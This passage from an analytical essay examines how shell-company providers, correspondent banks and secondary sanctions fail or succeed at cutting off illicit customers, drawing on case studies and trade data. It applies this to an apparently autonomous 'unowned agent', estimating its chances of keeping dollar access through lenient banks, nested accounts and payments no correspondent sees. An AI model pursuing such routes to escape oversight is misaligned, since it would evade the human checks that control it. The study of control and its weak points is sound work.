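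They varied the emails at random to see what made providers stricter. Telling providers about the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra to avoid the rules made providers much less likely to ask for certified documents. Customers whose details suggested corruption received fewer replies, but the providers that did reply were no stricter with them. Providers were more careful with customers who appeared to have links to terrorism, though some still offered them anonymous companies.

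The 22% that asked for no identity documents were a share of the providers that replied, and most did not reply. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results as shares of all enquiries, along with those from a second round ten years later.

| What the provider did | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
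| Asked for certified identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified documents | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identity documents | 8.7% | 10% |

Only the providers in the last row would accept a customer with no identity documents. Coverage for such a customer was about 91% in the first round, yet finding a willing provider would have taken only about 11 emails on average. If providers decide independently, 20 emails give an 84% chance of finding at least one. The remaining 9% or so is a measured value for the probability $p$ in the weakest-link formula, and it is far higher than the 0.1% in the earlier illustration.

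The researchers were surprised to find that anonymous companies were harder to get in tax havens than elsewhere. The average customer would have had to approach more than 25 providers in tax havens, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in OECD countries. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States did especially badly. American firms ignored 78% of the emails, probably because many deal only with domestic customers, but 274 of the 660 that replied were willing to set up a company without identification. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, which are especially likely to sell to foreigners, were among the least concerned about identification.

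*Anonymous shell companies*, a peer-reviewed analysis by Allred, Findley and colleagues covering 1,639 firms in 176 countries, also found OECD firms less compliant. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, an account by one of the experimenters, describes an American radio journalist who tried the same thing in 2012. A firm in Belize asked him for identification, but one in Delaware did not.

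Pressure seems to explain much of the pattern. Rich countries dominated the Financial Action Task Force and spent years pushing havens to tighten their laws, while nobody could push the rich countries as hard. *Global Shell Games* also reports that in several countries that regulate these providers, the providers almost always asked for documents. Many countries, including the United States at the time, did not license the providers at all.

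Tighter law did not reliably produce stricter practice. Findley and colleagues compared the experiment's results with a database of financial laws in 61 jurisdictions. By 2015 even the worst of them had stronger laws than most of the best had in 1990. But differences in the laws in 2010 accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how providers behaved. The researchers call that link relatively strong, but it looks rather weak for rules meant to prevent anonymous offers. The share of such offers rose slightly between the two rounds of the experiment.

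The change is too small to show that things got worse, since the second list of providers differed from the first and some firms had closed. Some providers that offered a company by email might also have asked for documents before filing the papers. Still, the figures show no clear improvement, even though several governments had by then created public registers of company owners. Britain's register did not check what people entered, and one company's listed owner was a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

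## Correspondent banking: a lenient bank depends on stricter ones

An anonymous company can receive payments only if a bank opens an account for it, and some bank usually will. But a small bank abroad needs a correspondent bank to move dollars, and the correspondent may be much stricter.

### How a small foreign bank pays in dollars

*On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that most payment systems serve one country and one currency. A small bank in Riga normally cannot join the American system, so it opens a dollar account with a bank in New York, its correspondent.

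Suppose that a trading company with an account at the Riga bank owes $10,000 to a supplier in Texas.

1. The company tells the Riga bank to pay, and the Riga bank reduces the company's balance by $10,000.
2. The Riga bank sends an instruction to its correspondent, usually over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks share.
3. The correspondent checks the instruction, takes $10,000 from the Riga bank's account and sends it through the American payment system to the supplier's bank.
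4. The supplier's bank adds $10,000 to the supplier's balance.

Incoming payments follow the same route in reverse. If the supplier were in Kenya, the dollars would normally still pass through New York, from the Riga bank's correspondent to the Kenyan bank's.

The correspondent normally sees the names and account numbers of the payer and payee, the amount, and sometimes a short reason for the payment. It can check the names against sanctions lists and look for unusual patterns. It has no copy of the company's papers, has never met the owner, and sees the company's other payments only if they also pass through New York. Its customer is the Riga bank, so it relies on that bank's know-your-customer checks.

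A correspondent bank may not get answers when it asks about another bank's customers. In 2020 New York State's financial regulator, DFS (2020), fined Deutsche Bank, partly over its work as correspondent for FBME, a bank run from Cyprus. In 2007 Deutsche Bank asked about one of FBME's corporate clients, and FBME replied that it knew who owned the company but that Cypriot confidentiality law prevented it from saying. Deutsche Bank kept FBME as a customer and flagged another payment by the same company three years later. The American government eventually determined that the owner was a Russian businessman connected to a Syrian weapons research facility.

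### Accounts inside accounts

If the Riga bank loses its account in New York, it can open a dollar account at another foreign bank, say in Vienna, that still has a New York account. The New York correspondent then takes the $10,000 from the Vienna bank's account. When one bank uses another bank's correspondent account like this, it is called a nested account. The correspondent may not know that the Riga bank is involved. It relies on the Vienna bank to check the Riga bank and on the Riga bank to check the company.

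A small bank may nest because it has no affordable alternative, so nesting is not dishonest in itself, but a correspondent has to look for it. DFS found that Deutsche Bank had not consistently given its staff procedures for working out whether other foreign banks were using a client bank's account.

Firms that are not banks can add another level. An unowned agent could pay through a firm that had itself passed a bank's checks, much as MaxiDed's customers used its merchants.

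### Coverage one level up

A lenient bank is useful to its customers only while other banks deal with it. If every correspondent refuses it, its customers lose access to dollars even though the bank still accepts them. High coverage among correspondents can therefore make up for gaps among the banks below them, just as McColo's two network suppliers made up for its refusal to remove spammers.

The weakest-link problem returns at the higher level, however, because the lenient bank needs only one correspondent. Suppose that $b$ lenient banks would accept the agent, that $c$ correspondents offer dollar accounts, and that each correspondent accepts each lenient bank with probability $q$, independently of the rest. The agent can use dollars if at least one of the $bc$ possible pairs forms, which has the probability

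$$P = 1-(1-q)^{bc}.$$

With ten lenient banks and 20 correspondents, there are 200 possible pairs. If each correspondent refuses each lenient bank 99% of the time, the agent still has an 87% chance of access to dollars. At a 99.9% refusal rate, the chance falls to 18%. These inputs are illustrative. Nested accounts would raise both chances, because every ordinary foreign bank willing to hold an account for a lenient one adds routes.

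So correspondents also have to refuse lenient banks almost without exception. This is easier for them than for ordinary banks because there are fewer correspondents, regulators already supervise them, and they judge a limited number of banks with names and records instead of millions of unknown applicants.

### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, bought a Finnish bank in 2007 and with it an Estonian business that served customers outside Estonia, many of them in Russia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as true when it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud, describes how lenient the Estonian operation was. Staff opened accounts for companies they knew were shells and sometimes created the shells for a fee. Representatives could open accounts from Russia without sending the papers to Estonia. The branch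 also served unregulated money-transfer firms, which made payments for people the branch could not identify.

Foreign customers generated more than half of the branch's profits over its lifetime. According to DFS, the branch held 0.5% of Danske's assets in 2011 and earned 11% of the bank's profits.

Many of these customers wanted to pay in dollars, so the branch needed American accounts. Between 2007 and 2016 it moved about $160 billion for them through three New York banks, which the Justice Department does not name. The first was probably JPMorgan, because the Danish Courts' *Kendelse om edition*, a ruling on the disclosure of documents, lists a message in which JPMorgan told Danske that it wanted to end their correspondent relationship. The dates in the DFS order suggest that the second was Deutsche Bank.

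| Correspondent | Period | Dollar payments | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1, probably JPMorgan | By 2008 to 2013 | $34 billion for foreign customers in 2011–2013 | Bank 1 wanted to leave and let Danske close the account itself |
| Bank 2, probably Deutsche Bank | October 2007 to October 2015 | $267 billion for the whole branch | Bank 2 stopped |
| Bank 3 | October 2013 to January 2016 | $3.8 billion for foreign customers | Danske closed the foreign business |

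In September 2008, employees at the Estonian branch told Bank 1's visiting compliance staff that the branch advised customers who had attracted Bank 1's attention to split their business among two or three companies. Bank 1 asked the branch to stop, and Danske executives replied that Bank 1 had misunderstood. In December 2011, Bank 1 asked about a shell company that appeared to be dealing with sanctioned parties, and whether the branch knew of any affiliates. The branch replied that it had nothing to add, although the company's owner had three other accounts there. The shell company's account was closed, but the owner kept using the other three.

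By mid-2013 Bank 1 was ready to drop the account, but it wanted to keep the rest of Danske's business, so it let Danske close the account voluntarily within 90 days. Danske's chief risk officer preferred this to having Bank 1 close it, and wanted a strategy "before the next one drops out". Danske then told Bank 3 that it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers, but did not mention Bank 1's concerns. On the application forms, the branch's head of compliance falsely stated that it had no high-risk customers, and the branch also falsely claimed to monitor payments automatically. Bank 3 opened the account in October 2013, as Bank 1's 90 days were running out.

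Two months later a senior employee in Estonia told Danske's management that foreign customers were using shell companies and might be laundering money. Internal auditors confirmed much of this within days. Danske did not tell its correspondents, and it wound the business down so slowly that about $40 billion more passed through American banks from 2014 to 2016. In May 2015 Bank 3 asked Danske to stop sending payments for shell companies, but Danske took no action for three months. When Bank 2 withdrew, Danske moved that bank's share of the business to Bank 3 as well, and more than $200 million of it passed through Bank 3 before the foreign business closed in January 2016.

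### Why strict correspondents did not stop the flow

Deutsche Bank remained a correspondent for Danske's Estonian branch for years after it considered the branch high risk. It rated the branch eight out of ten for risk in 2007, nine in 2009 and ten in 2010. In November 2013 a compliance director drafted a memo that gave grounds for closing the accounts, but apparently never sent it. Deutsche Bank stayed because it valued its worldwide relationship with Danske and believed it could control the risk. It stopped serving the branch on 7 October 2015, after other large Western banks had begun to pull back from the region in early 2014.

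Monitoring individual payments achieved little. Deutsche Bank cleared 1.6 million payments for the branch and identified 340 as suspicious, or about one in 4,800. The true number must have been far higher. The translating agent's small payments would be even harder to notice.

Bank 1's departure was also private. Acquiring banks can add merchants they have dropped to a shared list, but nothing comparable warned Bank 3, and Danske could present the move as its own decision. According to *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*, from Eesti Pank, the country's central bank, Danske's cross-border payments grew strongly until 2014 and then fell sharply. Losing one correspondent in 2013 apparently did not slow them at first. The release also notes that Versobank, a much smaller Estonian bank, handled unusually large cross-border volumes between 2013 and 2016. Some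 of Danske's customers may have gone there, though the totals cannot show that.

Danske agreed to forfeit about $2 billion several years after it had closed the business. Deutsche Bank paid New York $150 million in 2020 under an order that also covered FBME and the accounts of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Federal Reserve (2023) fined it a further $186 million, partly over weak controls on its dealings with the Estonian branch. Fines of this size should make other correspondents more careful, but Deutsche Bank's came too late to affect the decision it had to make in 2013.

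### Section 311 and the end of ABLV

The American government can also act on all correspondents at once. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law, lets the Treasury impose special measures when it has reasonable grounds to consider a foreign bank, a country, a type of account or a class of transactions a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury has given this power to its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026) describes five such measures. The first four require American financial firms to collect, keep or report information, and the fifth prohibits or restricts correspondent accounts that involve the foreign bank.

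Before it uses the fifth measure, FinCEN must consult other parts of the government and consider the effects on the payment system and on legitimate business. These requirements probably make the measure harder to use against a bank as large as Danske than against a small one. Unlike secondary sanctions, the measure places legal duties only on American firms.

FinCEN usually begins with a finding and a proposed rule, on which the public can comment. Banks in the United States and elsewhere often cut ties as soon as FinCEN announces the proposal, according to *FinCEN Names Latvian Bank Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2018), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. For example, FinCEN published its finding on FBME on 15 July 2014, and by 18 July Deutsche Bank had decided to end the relationship. Deutsche Bank had processed more than $618 billion for FBME and had rated it high-risk since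 2005.

The Latvian bank ABLV collapsed almost as quickly. On 13 February 2018 FinCEN announced a finding that customers used ABLV to launder money and evade sanctions, including in connection with North Korea's missile programme. American banks had already closed ABLV's own accounts, but many still processed its payments through the accounts of other foreign banks. The European Central Bank, which supervised ABLV, describes what followed in its *‘Failing or Likely to Fail’ Assessment of ABLV Bank, AS* (2019).

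Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and ABLV could no longer make payments in dollars. It also had difficulty raising cash against its securities. It asked Latvia's central bank for €480 million in emergency loans and received €297 million. On 18 February the ECB instructed the Latvian regulator to suspend ABLV's payments, and on 23 February it declared the bank failing or likely to fail. ABLV had met its capital requirements at the end of 2017, but it lacked cash and the confidence of its customers.

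The process took ten days. The public still had until 17 April to comment on FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018). The rule never took effect, and FinCEN withdrew the proposal in 2024 because ABLV had lost its licence and was in liquidation. The ECB pointed to two earlier cases, in 2005 and 2015, in which banks also left the market.

ABLV fell much faster than Danske's Estonian business because every correspondent got the same news on the same day and had the same reason to act on it. No bank could expect to profit quietly from the others' refusals, as Bank 3 had unwittingly done. The proposal also covered payments through other foreign banks, so nested accounts offered little protection. In the formula's terms, the refusals were no longer independent, so extra correspondents gave ABLV no extra chances.

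It is less clear what happened to ABLV's customers. FinCEN reports that foreigners' deposits in Latvia have fallen substantially and attributes much of the decline to Latvia's own legal reforms. Neither FinCEN nor the ECB traced where the money went.

### How the United States has used the power since 2025

FinCEN has invoked section 311 repeatedly since 2003, according to a note by the law firm WilmerHale, *FinCEN’s 311 Action Targets Swiss MBaer and High-Risk Financial Crime* (2026). In May 2025 it proposed to cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian business that it accused of laundering money for North Korean hackers and for gangs running investment scams. The final rule came on 14 October 2025, according to the announcement in NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) Updates*. It banned correspondent accounts for Huione and required American firms to check that Huione was not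 using the accounts of other foreign banks.

Another proposal concerns transactions with ten Mexican gambling businesses that FinCEN linked to a drug-trafficking organisation. The law firm Cooley's *FinCEN’s NPRM Signals an Expanded Use of Section 311* treats this as a wider use of the power because it targets a class of transactions instead of a bank.

The U.S. Treasury's early 2026 proposal to cut off MBaer, a small private bank in Zurich, suggests how illicit customers move to new banks when they lose access to old ones. MBaer opened in December 2018. FinCEN alleges that from 2020 it handled money stolen from Venezuela's state oil company. The people moving that money would have been looking for new banks at the time, because investigators were closing in on the old ones. The allegation rests partly on press reports, and no court has tested it. The Treasury also claims, according to AMLP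 Forum's *U.S. Treasury proposes cutting Swiss bank MBaer Merchant Bank AG off*, that MBaer moved over $100 million through the American financial system for illicit actors with Russian and Iranian connections. The Swiss regulator took its own action against the bank. If FinCEN is right, such customers were able to use a new, lenient bank for several years before anyone stopped them.

Section 311 would be an awkward tool against unowned agents. It requires a money-laundering concern, and a bank would not create one just by opening accounts for agents that do honest translation work. But a bank that accepted customers without knowing who they were would probably attract launderers, and if Section 311 were used against it, the agents would lose their dollar access too.

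### A shrinking network

The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks that meets at the Bank for International Settlements, tracks correspondent banking through SWIFT messages. For each pair of countries, it counts the banks that exchange payment messages, so a bank that deals with ten countries counts ten times. According to the committee's figures for 2020, as reported by WOCCU, the world body for credit unions, this count fell by about 25% between 2011 and 2020. In 2020 alone it fell by 4%, while the value of payments rose by 7%.

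When the total fall in correspondents stood at 22%, Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* reported that Latin America had lost the most and North America the fewest. BIS's *New correspondent banking data* shows that most jurisdictions still had more than 100 active relationships in 2018.

The 25% fall in relationships is a poor measure of any rise in coverage, because banks end relationships for reasons other than distrust of a client, such as a merger or too little business from a country. Many have also de-risked, withdrawing from whole groups of customers or countries because checking them costs more than their business brings in. This shuts out honest banks and their customers along with lenient ones. Even if every lost relationship had belonged to a lenient bank, the effect would be modest. In the illustration with 200 possible pairs and a 99% refusal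 rate, removing a quarter of the pairs lowers the agent's chance of access to dollars from 87% to 78%.

Some of the banks that lost direct accounts must also have turned to nested ones, as ABLV did. The number of direct relationships then falls, while payments from the same customers still reach New York.

Concentration matters more than the fall in numbers. If a few large correspondents handle most of the payments, regulators have fewer firms to watch and each firm sees more of the traffic, but a lapse at one of them does more damage. Deutsche Bank was the largest of the few Western banks still serving FBME in 2014, and it remained a correspondent for Danske's Estonian branch for two years after Bank 1 had left.

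### Payments that no correspondent sees

If the payer and the payee have accounts at the same bank, the bank lowers one balance and raises the other. It sends no message to a correspondent in New York, even if the balances are in dollars. Two agents with accounts at one lenient bank could trade with each other for years without any correspondent learning of it. They would need a correspondent only when one wanted to pay somebody at another bank.

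Payments in the local currency usually stay within the country's own payment system and don't pass through American correspondents. Danske's figures suggest how much money can bypass them. *Danske Bank Alleges Former Staff Knowingly Assisted Money Launderers*, published by ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, describes a report commissioned by the bank that linked its Estonian branch's foreign customers to €200 billion of payments between 2007 and 2015. That is roughly $260 billion at the average exchange rate of those years, while the Justice Department traced $160 billion through American banks. The two totals may not count payments in the same way, but a large part of the business probably never passed through a New York account. ABLV could not fall back on euros in the same way, because its depositors fled as soon as it lost its access to dollars.

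People can also avoid banks by using cash, informal money-transfer networks or cryptocurrency. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper, the Bank for International Settlements has warned that the loss of correspondent relationships could push people towards unregulated "shadow payments". Huione's alleged clients included hackers and cryptocurrency scammers, who can send it coins without a bank account. The October 2025 rule makes it harder for Huione to turn those coins into dollars at a bank.

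## Sanctions: how far threats against third parties extend coverage

Section 311 binds only American firms, so it hurts a lenient foreign bank only if that bank or its customers need dollars. A government that wants to stop a foreign bank from serving someone in any currency has to threaten the bank itself. The United States did this to foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's war economy. Economists have since measured how much trade the sanctions stopped, how much was rerouted and how much more Russia paid for its imports.

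### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions bind the people and firms of the country that imposes them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American companies could no longer sell Russia certain computer chips, and American banks could not make payments for Russian firms on the US sanctions list. A foreign bank could break the same rules by sending a forbidden payment through New York. But a Turkish trader who sold Russia a Turkish product for roubles was not covered.

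Coverage under primary sanctions is therefore high among the countries that impose them and low elsewhere. Jiao estimates that after the first Russian banks lost access to SWIFT, exports to Russia fell by 24% from the European Union and by 53% from the United States, on top of the direct effect of their export controls. Chinese exports fell by less than 5%. J.P. Koning argues on his blog Moneyness (2024) that primary sanctions often do little more than shift trade from one route to another.

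Secondary sanctions penalise outsiders who deal with someone already under sanctions. As Mondaq's *New secondary sanctions heighten risks for foreign financial institutions* explains, they apply even if the transaction involves no American and no dollars. The outsider usually risks losing access to American customers and banks, so it has to weigh that access against its business with the sanctioned party.

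President Biden's order of 22 December 2023, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation’s Harmful Activities* (Federal Register, 2023), allows sanctions against any foreign financial institution that handles a significant transaction for Russia's military industry, including payments for certain goods. The Treasury can close the institution's correspondent accounts in the United States or freeze everything it owns there. The order also applies to insurers, money-transfer firms and operators of card systems.

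In June 2024 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, widened its threat against foreign banks. Under its guidance (OFAC, 2024), a bank risked sanctions if it served anyone the United States had blocked under its main Russia order, except in permitted trade such as food, medicine and energy. OFAC's examples of high-risk institutions include a medium-sized bank that opens an office in Russia and advertises in Russian to attract customers whom other banks are dropping. This is the kind of lenient counterparty the weakest-link objection relies on.

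### When accepting the customer still pays

Suppose that a bank earns $a$ a year from its Russian customers and that access to the American financial system is worth $V$ to it. If it keeps those customers, there is a probability $\pi$ each year that the Treasury will cut it off. Roughly, the bank gains by keeping them only if

$$a > \pi V.$$

A hypothetical bank that earns $2 million a year from Russian business and values its American access at $500 million should drop that business once the annual risk of losing that access exceeds 0.4%. If its American access is worth only $10 million, it can accept an annual risk of up to 20%, and a bank with no American business has no access to lose.

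So a threat that deters large banks can fail with small ones. Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo said that major banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were already mostly careful, and that the order was meant for smaller institutions, according to an AFP report (Tandon, 2023). A small bank can also charge more. If the one with $10 million at stake triples its Russian income to $6 million, the risk it can accept rises to 60%.

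The probability $\pi$ depends on whether the Treasury carries out its threats. A lawyer quoted in Global Trade Review's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* doubted that the order would deter banks in countries unwilling to follow American sanctions. She said the test would be whether the Treasury used the new power to sanction foreign banks, which it had not yet done.

### Payments after December 2023

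The threat had a large effect before the Treasury carried it out. Turkish banks halted transactions with Russia for a month and stopped opening accounts for Russian customers, according to Moneyness, and Turkish exports to Russia in January 2024 were 39% lower than a year earlier. Mind's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says exports fell by a third in the first quarter, to $2.1 billion. Exports in June were $670 million, 30% lower than the previous June, according to Turkish statistics cited in Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia*. The June figure is slightly below the monthly average for the first quarter, so trade had not recovered after six months.

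Turkish exports to Russia and its neighbours of goods with both civilian and military uses fell by 40%, to $93 million, so the trade did not simply shift to the neighbours. Exporters who wanted to send these goods through Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan or Georgia would also have needed a bank there. Koning (2024), citing customs figures from the Russian news outlet The Bell, reports that Russia's imports from Kazakhstan had fallen by 24.5% since the start of 2024.

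The evidence on the Emirates is thinner. Adeyemo told Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, in *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*, that less money was moving between Russia and Turkey, the Emirates and Kazakhstan. But he was judging his own policy, and his claim about the Emirates is difficult to check. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a study for the Kyiv School of Economics by Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), lists the Emirates among the countries with missing trade data.

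Other causes may have contributed to the fall in Turkish trade, but EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) found that payment difficulties were holding down Russia's imports. Strong demand and the rouble's gain in real value would normally have raised them. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026), a review by a Bank of Finland economist, cites research showing that much of Russian exporters' revenue was stuck abroad as trade credit, which Russia could not use to pay its foreign bills.

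GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* gives a different account of the same months. Trade between Russia and the larger developing economies kept growing after the order, it notes, and Russian fossil fuel exports to China, India, Turkey and Brazil rose steadily. However, the Treasury had exempted energy payments, so growing oil sales are poor evidence that the threat failed. They do show how much trade the United States chose to exempt. Some oil payments still slowed, according to bne IntelliNews' *US claims sanctions success*, presumably because banks did not want to risk going beyond the exemption.

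Chinese trade held up best. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that China's total trade with Russia rose from $146.9 billion in 2021 to a record $254 billion in 2024, though BOFIT attributes much of the increase to higher prices. In the first nine months of 2025, trade was 9% lower than a year earlier. In June 2026, The Moscow Times quoted a source close to the Russian government who complained that China still sometimes stopped payments. The United States has kept its threat in place. In March 2026, the president extended the national emergency behind the order for another year (Federal Register, 2026).

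### Trade that nobody had banned

A threat can also reduce trade that no government ever bans. In *Threat of Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) used Russian customs records to study the Western export bans that followed the first wave in March and April 2022. Governments had announced that they would ban more goods if the war continued, but not which ones. Exporters could still guess which goods might be next, because when one country banned a product, others often did the same months later.

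Egorov and colleagues found that trade in products that were later banned fell many months before the bans took effect. Trade also fell in products that one Western country had banned and another never did. They estimate that the escalation after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion by the end of 2023, or about a month and a half of its pre-war imports. Two thirds of this was trade that stayed legal throughout. Each threatened trade fell less than each banned one, but many more trades were threatened.

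The exporters in this study were in countries that had imposed sanctions, so it doesn't directly measure how Turkish or Chinese banks react. It does suggest why an unclear threat such as "significant transaction" might change behaviour before anyone has paid a penalty. The effect on trade that was never banned also weakened in later waves, probably because firms got better at predicting which goods were safe. If so, a government that wants vagueness to keep working has to keep surprising people, which is hard on lawful businesses.

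### Goods that came by another route

The export bans come closest in this trade to a refusal by a large group of suppliers. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), by the same economists, matched the sanctions lists of 35 countries to Russian customs records. The banned combinations of product and country had made up 36% of Russia's imports by value before the war. The paper compared them with combinations that remained legal, before and after the invasion.

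Imports of the banned combinations fell by 55% relative to the others, and the gap had reached nearly 72% by December 2023. Imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by almost 150%. Russia's total imports of the affected products fell by 27%, so rerouting had made up for about half of the loss.

Russian customs forms record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made, so the researchers could see where the goods in the extra shipments were made. About two thirds of the increase consisted of goods from the countries that had banned them. A German component might, for example, go to a trader in Turkey and from there to Russia. The country in the middle was lenient, but so was the seller in the strict country, who sold to a middleman without finding out, or without caring, who the final buyer was.

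*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) used the trademarks in Russian customs records and found that direct imports of Western brands dropped sharply, while traders in third countries supplied a significant part of the shortfall. Korhonen and Simola compared exports from 26 sanctioning countries and 14 others between 2018 and 2023, and also conclude that Russia replaced some but not all of the goods it lost.

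Some buyers and sellers also report a false customs code, which makes a banned product look like a permitted one. Simola notes that customs officers find this very difficult to detect, and suggests banning more products so that fewer permitted codes remain. The pharmacies that had their card payments recorded as groceries used the same method.

The studies disagree about the goods that matter most to the Russian army. In *Working Around Sanctions*, a policy brief from the French research centre CEPII, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that by 2023 other countries had fully replaced, by volume, the supply of 37% of sanctioned products, hardly more than the 33% for products without sanctions. For strategic products, such as the bearings and navigation equipment found in Russian weapons, the share was 73%. They also report that Russia spent more on strategic goods than before the war.

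Risinger and Hilgenstock studied the 50 types of goods on the West's list of such items and found nearly the opposite. The value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period and had not returned to its pre-war level. The two groups used different data, and Risinger and Hilgenstock's covers about two more years. Part of the difference may also come from counting products rather than their value, which gives a cheap bearing that China has replaced the same weight as a type of processor worth hundreds of times more. Simola shows that trade in several important items, including processors and transistors, fell in value between 2021 and 2024, so Risinger and Hilgenstock's figures seem the safer guide for electronics.

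No source disputes that some of these goods still reach Russia. China now supplies about 75% of them, compared with 25% to 30% before the war. Hong Kong replaced Western suppliers of processors and some other chips, but Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of these chips are still Western products shipped by a longer route. Ukrainian investigators regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

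### What Russia paid

If a few willing sellers remain, a buyer can still get the goods, but those sellers can charge more. Several groups have tried to measure how much more Russia pays.

BOFIT's researchers compared prices in 2021 and 2024. According to Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, the median price of sanctioned products that Russia bought from China rose by 87%, while prices for such products from other countries rose by 9%. RBC-Ukraine's *China hikes prices for Russian military industry* describes the 9% as the rise for similar goods that China sold to other customers. In both accounts, prices rose much more for Russia's purchases from China.

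| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BOFIT, in Ma | Chinese sanctioned goods sold to Russia, 2024 and 2021 | 87% dearer |
| BOFIT, in Ma | Turkish sanctioned goods sold to Russia and to other markets, price rise | 25% to 55% more |
| Simola | Chinese sanctioned goods and other products, price rise | 40% to 60% more |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic goods sold to Russia, after and before the invasion | 122% dearer |
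| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority goods: what Russia and other customers pay China, 2025 | About 300% dearer |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority goods: what Russia pays all suppliers and the world price | Under 50% dearer for most of the war |

A premium of 300% means that Russia pays four times as much as China's other customers, which seems hard to reconcile with a premium under 50% over the world price, especially as China is the main supplier. The two figures differ partly because Russia pays its other suppliers little extra, or even gets a discount, in two of the largest groups of goods. China's ordinary prices may also be well below the world average. If China sells a part elsewhere for $35 and the world price is $100, a Russian buyer who pays $140 pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 40% more than the world price.

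These figures are all average customs values per item or kilogram, so a change in quality looks like a change in price. If Russia's arms factories buy better bearings than they did in 2021, the average price rises even if no seller has raised its prices. Risinger and Hilgenstock note that Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. They do not claim that sanctions caused the premium, and they say the premium against the world price appears to have fallen in recent months. Their results also depend heavily on how they treat extreme values.

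Sanctions can also do damage that doesn't show up as higher prices. Russian firms surveyed for one of Simola's earlier studies often found substitutes from China and elsewhere worse than the goods they replaced, and Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia's new suppliers charged less than its old Western ones.

Still, Emlinger and Lefebvre could separate some of the causes of the rise in Russian import prices, which averaged 13% after the invasion. Extra transport and insurance accounted for about 3%, and the sellers' own prices rose by about 9%. Re-exports of Western goods did not explain the overall rise, so they conclude that it came mainly from sellers taking a larger profit. Competition had fallen because Western firms had left.

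### A tax that the lenient seller collects

Ball bearings illustrate the effect of a premium. Between 2021 and 2024 the value of Chinese bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%. For every 100 bearings that had cost Russia $100, it now got 87 and paid $176. At the old price those 87 would have cost $87, so about half of the bill was the premium. BOFIT concludes that the sanctions limited Russia's access to critical goods. Russia did get fewer bearings, but it still got most of the bearings it wanted.

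A complete refusal by all suppliers would work like a wall, since no price would get the buyer anything. Partial refusal works more like a tax. If the premium is $\tau$, so that the buyer pays $1+\tau$ times the old price, a standard way to describe the fall in purchases is

$$\frac{Q}{Q_0} = (1+\tau)^{-\varepsilon},$$

where $Q_0$ is the old quantity, $Q$ is the new one, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the buyer responds to price. The price of the bearings doubled, so $\tau$ was about 1, and a fall of 13% implies that $\varepsilon$ was about 0.2. A buyer with $\varepsilon$ equal to 1 would have bought half as many. The true response was probably stronger than 0.2, because the war increased Russia's need for bearings at the same time.

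The premium can therefore serve as a rough measure of coverage in a market where nobody can count the refusals. It is near zero if most suppliers accept the customer, and it rises as willing suppliers become scarcer or run greater risks. A surge in demand also raises prices, so the premium should be read together with the quantity. For computer-controlled machine tools and their parts, the premium Russia pays China is close to 300%, yet this is the only group of high-priority goods that Russia now imports in greater amounts than before the controls. Some of that premium must reflect urgent demand from Russia's arms industry.

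Unlike an ordinary tax, this one goes largely to the sellers who accept the customer, and that weakens the deterrent. A higher premium raises $a$ in the bank's calculation and so raises the risk at which accepting the customer is still profitable, much as closing one tax haven raises what the last one can earn. Secondary sanctions counter this by raising $\pi$. Competition between lenient sellers would hold the premium down, but Russia's factories have few alternatives to Chinese machine tools.

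Sellers also get lower prices when most buyers refuse them. Simola reports that Russian oil sold for an average of $14 a barrel less than a comparable North Sea grade between 2023 and 2025, partly because China and India, which buy nearly 60% of Russia's oil exports, had strong bargaining positions. According to Re: Russia, discounts on Russian coal averaged 35% in 2022. According to the same analysis, Turkey spent about 30% more on Russian copper in 2024 than in 2021, or $1.2 billion. This did not make up for lost sales elsewhere, and Russia's total copper exports fell by more than 40%.

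The translating agent could face both taxes, on what it buys and on what it sells. If its income is $\mathbb{E}[R]$ and its running costs are $C_{\text{op}}$, it can survive an increase in all its costs of up to

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{C_{\text{op}}} - 1.$$

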